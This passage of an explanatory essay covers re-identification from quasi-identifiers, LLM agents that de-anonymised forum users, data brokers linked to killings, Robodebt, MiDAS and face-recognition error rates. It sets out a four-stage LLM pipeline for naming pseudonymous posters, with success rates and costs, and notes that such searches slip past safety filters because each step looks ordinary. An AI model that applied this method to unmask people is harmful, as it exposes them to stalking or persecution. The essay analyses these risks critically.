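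Hayes shows that spreading 300 million people evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays also gives 87%. The match may be a coincidence, but real areas have very unequal populations, which lowers the figure. Suppose one area has 1,000 people and another has 19,000, so the average is still 10,000. By the same arithmetic as before, 98% of people in the small area are unique and 72% in the large one. Because 19 out of 20 people live in the large area, the combined figure is 74%, compared with 84% if each area had 10,000 people.

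The Census Bureau's *Profile of General Demographic Characteristics for the United States* lists 281 million people in 2000, and Golle counted 33,233 ZIP code areas, so the average area held about 8,500 people. If all areas had been that size, roughly 86% of Americans would have been unique. But most lived in areas with larger populations than that. Golle's figure of 63% is about the share who would be unique in an area of 27,000 people.

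People of the same age also cluster in certain places. By Golle's formula, among *n* people with the same sex, age and ZIP code, about *n* × (364/365)^(*n* − 1) have a birthday that nobody else in the group shares. In a group of 60, that is about 51 people. At Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, a 21-year-old man shared his sex, age and ZIP code with 4,099 others in 2000, and by the formula almost none of them had a unique birthday. People over 50 are much easier to single out because fewer of them share each age.

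Golle's results also show how much the day and month of birth help to identify people. If a database gives only the year of birth, the share of people who are unique falls from 63% to 0.2%. People who are not unique may still be easy to find. Sex, county and full date of birth single out only 14.8% of Americans, but they place 43.6% in a group of five or fewer, which an investigator could check by hand.

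Even if your record is unique, someone can find you from it only if a second database holds the same facts with your name attached. Hayes cites Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, who objects that proving a match unique would take a perfect register of the whole population. Voter rolls leave out many people. If the right person is missing from the roll and someone else on it has the same sex, ZIP code and birthday, the program will name the wrong person without any sign of an error.

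Sweeney later tested the method on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles gave all three facts, and that her team named 241 of those, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. According to Hayes, voter rolls alone produced 130 names, at least 121 of them correct. A single public register was therefore enough to name about a fifth of the 579, well below either 63% or 87%.

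### From tables to ordinary writing

Other facts can identify people in the same way as a birthday. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe two classic results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of film preferences. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. As with birthdays, this works because there are far more combinations of places and hours than there are people. To put a name to one of those phone records, someone would still have needed to know from another source where that person had been on four occasions.

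These attacks used simple matching and needed data already arranged in tables. People who write on a forum under a pseudonym leave only scattered remarks about their work, city and hobbies, and until recently a person had to read them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models could read these remarks instead.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave the job to an agent, meaning a language model that can search the web and choose its next search from what it has found. The targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. They removed names, links and usernames, and gave the agent a summary of what each person had written. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision, the share of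 its identifications that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

Another experiment worked in the opposite direction, from known people to their anonymous accounts. The task was to find the accounts matching 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News. At 99% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method correctly identified 0.1% of the targets, which is one person. The system built on language models identified 45.1%, or about 445 people.

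That system works in four stages. A language model first picks out the facts in someone's posts that could help identify them. A search then finds the most similar profiles, and a model compares those more carefully and chooses one or none. Finally, the system estimates its confidence and gives no answer below a set level. When wrong answers had to be very rare, the careful comparison accounted for most of the recall, which was only 4.4% with the search alone. When one wrong answer in ten was acceptable, recall was 26.3% with the search alone and 54.2% with the full system.

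The Netflix method was at a disadvantage here because it was designed for film ratings and had to reduce each career to a list of 332 yes-or-no facts. A fairer test used people who discussed films on Reddit, a large discussion site, and gave both methods the same information about which films each person had mentioned and liked. At 99% precision, recall was zero for the Netflix method and only 2.8% for the newer system. At 90% precision, the newer system identified 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Language models seem to gain most of their advantage from using biographical remarks that no table contains, but they still need enough facts about a person to identify them.

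This is evidence about a narrow use of general models, since even the search stage relied on summaries that a general model had written. The older studies are better evidence that narrow systems can strip away anonymity. Their methods simply compared fields, but worked only on people whose information was already in a suitable table.

### Easier targets than real ones

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles were easier to identify than truly anonymous ones. Somebody who posts a link to his own CV is not trying to hide, and he probably writes more freely about himself than a whistleblower would. Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic, an AI company, had published after partly redacting them. The agent tried to identify 33 people who had talked about their past research. It seems to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers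 could not fully verify the names. That is a success rate of 27%, compared with 67% on Hacker News.

In the main tests, every target also had a match to find. In real life, many people who post anonymously have no second profile in the collection that someone is searching, and each of them is a chance to name an innocent stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

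Here *p* is the share of targets who have a match. *T* is the share of those matched targets that the system identifies correctly, and *M* is the share for whom it picks the wrong person. *F* is the share of targets without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. A system might have *T* at 50% and both *M* and *F* at 1%. If every target has a match, its precision, the share of the names it gives that are right, is 98%. If only one target in a hundred has a match, the same system's precision falls to 33%, so two out of three names it gives are wrong.

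An attacker can respond by requiring more confidence before accepting an answer. In a test on Reddit accounts, the researchers estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a system could find 9% of those matches while keeping its precision at 90%. That estimate is fragile because it requires the system to name a stranger for no more than about one in a million unmatched accounts. The researchers tested only about 5,000 such accounts, too few to establish an error rate that low even if the system made no errors on them.

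### Cheaper searches

Lermen and colleagues write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals the models used, but that the cost has changed. They estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a person hours, though none of the main experiments timed a human investigator.

If the estimate is roughly right, the effect depends on how many people somebody wants to find. At $1 to $4 each, trying to identify 10,000 anonymous critics of a government would cost $10,000 to $40,000. An investigator who spent three hours on each critic would need 30,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work. Few governments would have paid for that to identify people who had merely complained, but they would have paid for three hours of work to find one important dissident, so cheaper searching changes little for that person. It also changes little when a stalker has a single victim,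 because he may be willing to spend his evenings reading old posts.

Developers will find it hard to block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. The safety filters missed romance-baiting for a similar reason, since each message looked harmless on its own.

### From an address to an attack

Most people don't use a pseudonym for everything, so they are even easier to find. *Data brokers* are companies that collect and sell personal information. Some run people-search sites, where a visitor types in a name and gets home addresses, telephone numbers and the names of relatives. The broker has already linked the records, so the visitor needs no skill. Someone who has used camera glasses to identify a stranger by their face can then look up the stranger's address on one of these sites.

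In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter dressed as a police officer and drove to the homes of four Minnesota politicians. According to the Department of Justice's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* (2025), he shot and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, and made contact with no one at the next two homes. He then killed Melissa Hortman, a former Speaker of the state House, and her husband, Mark.

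Officers found several notebooks in Boelter's car. In an affidavit, the FBI (2025) described handwritten lists of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address next to her name. One notebook listed 11 people-search sites. The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025) reports that Boelter noted which sites were free and how much information each required. He also wrote that most property records in America are public.

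The FBI wrote in the affidavit that his preparations included "identifying" websites of this kind, but the affidavit does not establish that he used them to get any address. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported after the shootings that it was unclear whether he had used the search sites or public sources.

His guilty plea in June 2026 did not clearly settle the matter. *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota, cites court documents saying that he used the internet and GPS navigation to plan and carry out the attacks. MN Crime's *Boelter pleads guilty in Hortman killings, Hoffman shootings* (2026) reports that he acknowledged in court that he had recorded his targets' addresses and bought a GPS device. Neither account identifies where he got any of the addresses.

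Boelter probably at least tried the data brokers' sites, since he knew what each one asked for. Jeff Jockisch, whose company sells digital protection to executives, told The Record that the evidence of Boelter's use of data brokers was "overwhelming", which is too strong. Boelter may not have needed the sites, because he planned the attacks for months and property records are public, as he had noted himself. The sites may have saved him a good deal of time compiling dozens of people's addresses, but there is no evidence that Hortman would have been safe without them.

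Even with the right address, an attacker may not find the person at home. Scripps News' *Killer of Minnesota Democratic lawmaker and husband sentenced to consecutive life terms* (2026) reports that the killer went to the home of Kristin Bahner, a state representative, the same night, but she was on holiday with her family.

An earlier case involves a more direct claim that a killer used data brokers, though it comes from a victim rather than a court. In 2020 a lawyer named Roy Den Hollander, disguised as a delivery driver, went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically injured her husband. The Independent reports her statement that he had used data brokers to compile "a complete dossier" on the family, including their address and her route to work. A route to work is harder to get from a property register than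 an address is, so the brokers may have given him more than public records would have.

Jockisch also told The Record that data brokers get people killed every day and that police don't look for the connection. If he is right about the police, nobody has figures to support his claim of daily killings, but the small number of documented cases is also poor evidence that such killings are rare.

Getting an address taken down can be very slow. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after Salas's son, lets judges, police officers and certain other officials demand that brokers remove their details. KrebsOnSecurity's *Data Broker Radaris Loses Domains in Privacy Fight* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Atlas Data Privacy brought under that law in February 2024 against Radaris, a broker with a long reputation for ignoring such requests. Atlas says that new companies kept appearing on paper in places such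 as the Marshall Islands and the Seychelles, and that Radaris named one of them as the site's manager before that company existed. Atlas had to refile the case in June 2025 before a judge ordered that radaris.com and more than a dozen other web addresses be transferred to the plaintiffs.

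## What happens when officials act on matched records automatically?

The Minnesota gunman had to read what he found and act on it himself, but a government agency can link two databases and send out a demand for money without anyone reading the result. The programs that do this often only match names, divide one number by another and compare the answer with a threshold. If they can cause serious harm, a machine doesn't need to be intelligent to do so.

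### How Robodebt invented income

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had earned more than they reported, in a scheme the public came to call Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the program took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a longer period, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

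Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have left A$1,000 undeclared in each fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in total. The averaging also understates her earnings while she was working by A$13,000, but she was not on benefit then, so the second error does not offset the first.

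Both records in this example are correct and belong to the same woman, so better record linkage would not have helped her. The mistake was using a yearly figure to answer a question about a fortnight.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that it fails for many people who don't work standard full-time hours. It works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People who move on and off benefits often have irregular work, so the scheme was least accurate for the people it was checking.

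Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$300 a fortnight, someone who earns A$600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$150. Averaging gives A$300 for each fortnight, so the benefit would not be reduced.

The department knew early on how inaccurate the method was. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that in a 2014 internal analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. A method with that error rate was no basis for billing people, although the figure includes differences of any size in either direction, so it doesn't mean that 95% of people would have been overcharged.

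### Who had to prove what

Officials seldom used averaging before 2015, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the person's income had been regular. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was enough for the department to demand an explanation from the recipient. If the recipient failed to explain it, the department treated the averaged income as real and declared a debt. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

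This was often hard to do. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no telephone number. The letters told recipients to check the tax office's figures and submit payslips and bank statements online. By January 2017, a new law had removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left long before.

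In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than officials had assumed when they budgeted for the scheme. Under Robodebt's rules, anyone who didn't reply could end up with a debt, even if the reason was that they had moved house, were ill or didn't understand the letter.

The same rule makes the department's success rate misleading. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics described the rest as a "20 per cent error rate". Neither number measures accuracy, because if a recipient could not find her payslips and the department used averaging instead, her case counted among the 80% whether or not she owed anything.

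In July 2016, the department moved the process online. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during this phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). After a public outcry, the minister added a manual step before any calculation that used averaging. The scheme then continued for more than two years. A person at that step might have caught a duplicate record or a wrong name, but the averaging rule stayed in place.

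### The debts, the deaths and the law

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them by deducting money from later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

Some of these people had received too much in benefits. The Federal Court's settlement has a category for those whose debts, once officials recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the sum the government had recovered. So 433,000 is the number of people from whom the government claimed money without a proper legal basis, and the number who owed nothing is smaller.

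The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew of at least two such deaths in which the family had named the scheme as a factor. The Federal Court of Australia refers to many documented deaths connected with a debt. Its settlement allows people close to someone who died to claim for psychiatric illness if the debt materially contributed to the death. Suicide seldom has a single cause, so nobody can reliably count the deaths that would not have happened without Robodebt.

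In September 2015, the department learned that one of the men who died had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The Royal Commission found that his file should have carried a marker for vulnerable people. A program that decides whom to pursue from what is in the file cannot account for information that staff have left out.

In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry.

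Ministers wanted savings, and officials under pressure to deliver them avoided finding out whether the scheme was legal, or hid what they knew. Nobody seems to have set out to charge innocent people, but the recipients' lawyers later alleged that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. The case was settled, so that allegation was never tested at trial.

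The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a first settlement in June 2021. It required the government to pay A$112 million and to accept court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. After the Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. Of that, A$475 million is compensation, and SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered to share it. People who lost money to the scheme can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence, or submit a detailed claim for more. The court expects the last detailed claims to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

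Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The A$2.4 billion probably includes uncollected debts that the government cancelled, since the money it recovered and the two settlements add up to only about A$1.4 billion.

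### Fraud by computer in Michigan

From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent claims and impose penalties. Under Robodebt, the accusation was only that people had received too much money. An overpayment can result from an honest mistake, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a discrepancy between two records is weak evidence of intent.

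Michigan Public's *Two people falsely accused of unemployment fraud* (2019) reports that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. Based on those flags, the state seized money from bank accounts, took part of people's wages and charged interest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) states that the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer in August 2015.

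In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from those years and had reversed nearly half (about 47.5%) of the ones it had checked since January. The figure of 40,000 false accusations must cover a different group, since it is larger than the number of cases under review. Neither figure is the error rate for decisions that the computer made alone.

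The victims' class action took seven years. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) says that the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the case could cover only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That left out anyone who lost money in the system's first year. In the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the claimants argued that the agency had violated their right to due process, and the court allowed them to seek damages. According to MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022), the legislature then set aside US$20 million, equal to US$500 for each of the 40,000 flagged claims.

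### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For several years it used a model to score applications by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The model made officials more likely to investigate non-citizens, but it did not determine what happened to a family under investigation.

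That came from law and official practice. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros, if they could not account for a small part of their childcare costs. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted this reading until October 2019. Fraud teams also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used, and they didn't need a scoring model to do that.

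In September 2018, the Council of State's judges were still upholding the rule that ruined these families. The Council also advises the government, and Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch Digital Infrastructure* notes that in this role it warned the same month that a digital government could leave citizens caught in its systems indefinitely.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of thousands of parents. The government resigned the following month, and the state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. Even if the tax authority had chosen families at random, those who could not produce every receipt would have faced the same demands, so a fairer model would mainly have changed which families suffered, rather than how many.

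### Population registers and persecution

The benefits agencies wanted to save money. Other governments have used records to find people they meant to expel, imprison or kill, and officials had often compiled those records for ordinary purposes.

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, describe how Dutch officials built a population register in the 1930s that followed each person "from cradle to grave". H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, wrote in 1938 that it would simplify local government and help social research. Germany occupied the country in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities find people and deport them to the death camps.

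About 73% of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. The three countries differed in too many ways for these figures alone to show what effect the register had. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although as strangers in the country they might have been expected to find it harder to hide. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. That is plausible, but people who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to go into hiding.

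Historians disagree about how much of the Dutch death rate the register explains. Seltzer and Anderson cite the British historian Bob Moore among those who consider the register critical. Others give more weight to the German civilian administration and its police, the scarcity of escape routes, and the cooperation of Dutch officials. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, which a register covering the whole country cannot explain by itself.

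The register also depended on the people who maintained it, since a list of addresses goes out of date quickly if clerks stop recording when people move. *The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) examines how municipalities, the inspectorate of population registers and the Jewish Council processed personal data under the occupation, and how accurately and willingly each did so.

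In the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration in Rwanda used registration to fix people as "Hutu" or "Tutsi", categories that had been much looser. After colonial rule ended, local offices kept sending the capital monthly reports and annual lists of the population by ethnicity until the genocide began in April 1994. Seltzer and Anderson write that this information helped the killers plan and carry out the genocide, though they add that researchers had yet to establish its role in detail.

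Officials do not always need names to find the people they are looking for. In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped the army round them up for internment. Soldiers who can search a whole block mostly need to know which blocks to search. In research published in 2007, Seltzer and Anderson found that the bureau also gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area in 1943.

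Seltzer and Anderson found that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal seemed to motivate the statisticians and registrars they studied more than ideology or fear did. Many were respected experts who saw a chance to build better systems. The occupiers of the Netherlands certainly intended harm. There is no sign that Methorst did when he promoted the register, but his intentions gave no protection once someone else controlled it.

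These registers relied on paper and clerks, so they are evidence about the danger of records rather than of software. They show that a government can do enormous harm by looking people up, even slowly.

### Why the errors lasted

A program that averages income makes the same mistake for everyone with the same pattern of work, whereas if a caseworker misjudges one file, a colleague may still judge the next correctly. The program's errors don't cancel out, and they can seem trustworthy because they look consistent.

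Staff could do little to correct Robodebt's errors. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the scheme's automation as business rules that allowed no departure from specific, defined actions. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns, the Royal Commission found. The same day, the head of the department assured staff by email that the way of assessing income and calculating debts had not changed, which was false.

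Recipients could appeal, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the department kept applying the rule to everyone else. Most people had little reason to appeal, because someone with a debt of A$400 might have to spend days finding old payslips and preparing a case, and paying could be easier. An agency that treats payment as an admission will then count the case as a success.

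The bodies that could have examined the rule itself also failed. The Royal Commission found that two departments had deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, during a 2017 inquiry. The inquiry was one of the best opportunities to end the scheme.

### Are these failures of administration rather than AI?

The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", though it was one by the broad convention that counts fixed rules as AI. The more important objection is that blaming the software excuses the ministers and officials who chose an unlawful method, hid it from Cabinet and ignored the complaints.

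We can test the objection by asking what the software did, what people did, and what would have happened without the software. In Robodebt, the software found the discrepancies and, in the online phase, calculated the debts and notified recipients. People chose the averaging rule, made recipients disprove its results and kept it running after being warned. They could have used the same software almost harmlessly by treating a discrepancy as a reason to ask employers for fortnightly pay records. The objection is therefore right that people were to blame.

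The evidence is weaker on what would have happened without the software. Officials had been able to average incomes for years but seldom did. In July 2015, a year before the online system, staff began raising averaged debts through a partly manual process, and the use of averaging rose dramatically. So some of the harm did not require full automation. But to pursue hundreds of thousands of people, the department first had to compare their tax and benefit records, and doing that by hand would probably have cost too much to leave any savings.

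MiDAS probably made a large difference too, because the agency used it to decide which claimants had committed fraud. Officials working through the same claims one at a time would also have made false accusations, but they would have had to look at each claimant's file first.

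## What can cameras that recognise people do, and how often are they wrong?

Face recognition software supplies the name of a person whose face a camera has recorded, whereas the benefits agencies in Australia and Michigan already knew the names of the people they pursued. The software is a narrow system, so its errors and successes are direct evidence of what narrow systems can do.

### From a face to a list of numbers

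The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. *Face Recognition*, by NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), explains how the software works. The software first finds the face in a picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are roughly where the next step needs them. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a *template*.

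Developers train the network on many pictures of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Each number usually doesn't measure anything simple, such as the width of a nose.

The software then measures how close two templates are. One common method treats each list as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

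similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they are nearly at right angles.

Finally, the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner chooses the threshold and, as in record linkage, a higher one gives fewer false matches but more misses.

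NIST warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the scores are not probabilities, and that some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000. So when software in Jacksonville flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match", that did not mean there was an 85% chance that he had sold the stolen car.

### Checking one face and searching a list

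A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it checks a claimed identity by making one comparison, between the face in front of it and the stored face. The *false match rate* is how often a comparison of two different people's faces wrongly produces a match, which on a phone is the risk of letting in a stranger. Apple puts it at about one in a million for its phones.

A police camera has no claimed identity to check. It has to compare each passing face with every face on a *watchlist*, the set of stored faces that the police are looking for, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If the false match rate is *f*, a passer-by who is not on the list has a 1 − *f* chance of getting through one comparison without a false match. With *N* faces on the list, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of a false alert is

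1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose *f* is one in a billion and a million people who are not on the list walk past. With a list of 10,000 faces, each person has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alert, so the police can expect about 10. With a list of ten million, the chance is about 1 in 100, and the same software produces about 10,000 false alerts from the same crowd.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is a simplification. A man whose identical twin is on the list will probably set off an alert every time he walks past, while most people never will. NIST also points out that not all software searches a list by making *N* separate comparisons. Some programs adjust each score in light of the others, or arrange the list so they can search only part of it, and some of these keep their false alarm rate steady as the list grows. The formula would overestimate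 the number of false alerts from those programs.

According to NIST, police searches have historically used no similarity threshold. Given a picture from a crime scene, the software instead returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps eight, starting with the most similar. If the culprit's picture is not in the collection, all eight belong to innocent people, however good the software is, so the false alarm rate of such a search is 100%. Only a human investigation can clear the people it returns.

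A threshold helps only if the operator sticks to it. Grother gives an example based on Clearview AI's software, which uses one. A search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing, but when the operator lowers it to 42, the same search returns two leads.

### What the best software can do

Developers submit their software to NIST, which tests it on private photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in a list. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* explains that NIST compares programs at a threshold where three in every 1,000 searches for people not on the list cause a false alarm. On a list of 12 million faces, that would mean a false match rate of about one in four billion, by the formula above.

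The software is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million people and had cut its errors in identifying visa applicants at borders by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the company's own summary of its results, but the improvement fits the trend that Grother describes.

In a similar search, Grother put his 2004 portrait among pictures of 12 million other people and used ten programs to look for it with other photographs of himself. Some were in shadow or taken from awkward angles, and one, taken ten years later, showed him in full profile, yet the software still ranked his portrait first with a high score. Only a few harder pictures caused most of the programs to fail.

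Grother concludes that a search with recent, leading software will always succeed if the person is in the collection, the stored picture is not too old, and the new one is reasonably clear and unaltered. These conditions often don't hold outside a laboratory. A 2024 program from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored picture was ten years old and showed them in their early teens. Very small pictures also cause false matches. In one of Grother's examples, a face measuring 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score when compared with a picture of somebody else. A security camera across a car park may capture no more detail than that.

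### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

False matches are also much more common for some groups than others. NIST found more of them among people from Asia and Africa, women, the old and the very young, though not with every program. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they occur even in perfect photographs, because some people's faces are alike. False matches can also be more common for a group that had too few faces in the training data. Misses vary less between groups and depend more on the photograph, for example whether the camera underexposed dark skin.

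In one of NIST's examples, searches using the same threshold produced a false alarm about 1 time in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 time in 1,300 for Eastern European men, a difference of about 80 times. But NIST's test collection contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 17,188 Eastern European men, so each woman had more than five times as many similar people to be confused with. After adjusting for this, the false alarm rate per comparison was still about 15 times as high for East Asian women.

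The make-up of a watchlist therefore matters as well as its length. NIST gives the hypothetical example of a list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for comparisons between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men and zero between a man and a woman. If the police scan 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list, they should expect about 200 false alerts for the women and eight for the men, even though the list is mostly male.

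An operator can avoid much of the gap in false matches between groups by choosing better software. In NIST's test, one program's estimated false match rate was 60 times as high for West African women as for European women, while another's was about four times as high. NIST (2019) found that the programs that treated groups most equally in list searches were also among the most accurate. NIST advises operators to set the match threshold to suit the group with the most false alarms. This reduces false alarms for that group, but the software will miss more of the people the operator is looking for.

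### A year of London's cameras

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses NEC software to scan crowds in the street, a practice called live facial recognition. Cameras compare each face with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to a match. The force says it immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces from September 2024 to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. The force made 962 arrests and says that none followed a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

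The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This is the risk that someone walking past will set off a false alert. Dividing those 10 by the total number of alerts instead gives 0.48%, which is the risk that an officer who receives an alert is looking at the wrong person.

An officer can usually trust an alert in London because so many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. For every million faces, there were about 657 correct alerts and three false ones. If the police were looking for much rarer people, such as terrorists, there might be only one among every million people who passed. Even if the software always detected that person and its false alert rate stayed the same, there would be 3.2 false alerts for each correct one, so about 76% of alerts would be false. A search for something very rare mostly turns up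 mistakes, as happens with anonymous accounts that have no match.

London has also had far worse results. South West Londoner, citing deployment records, reports that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025.

Eight of the ten people the cameras wrongly flagged in the Met's report were black. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025), the force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on how many of the people who passed the cameras were black. The London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* gives a rough guide. More than half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average black populations, and the highest black share of the population it lists is 40%, in Thornton Heath.

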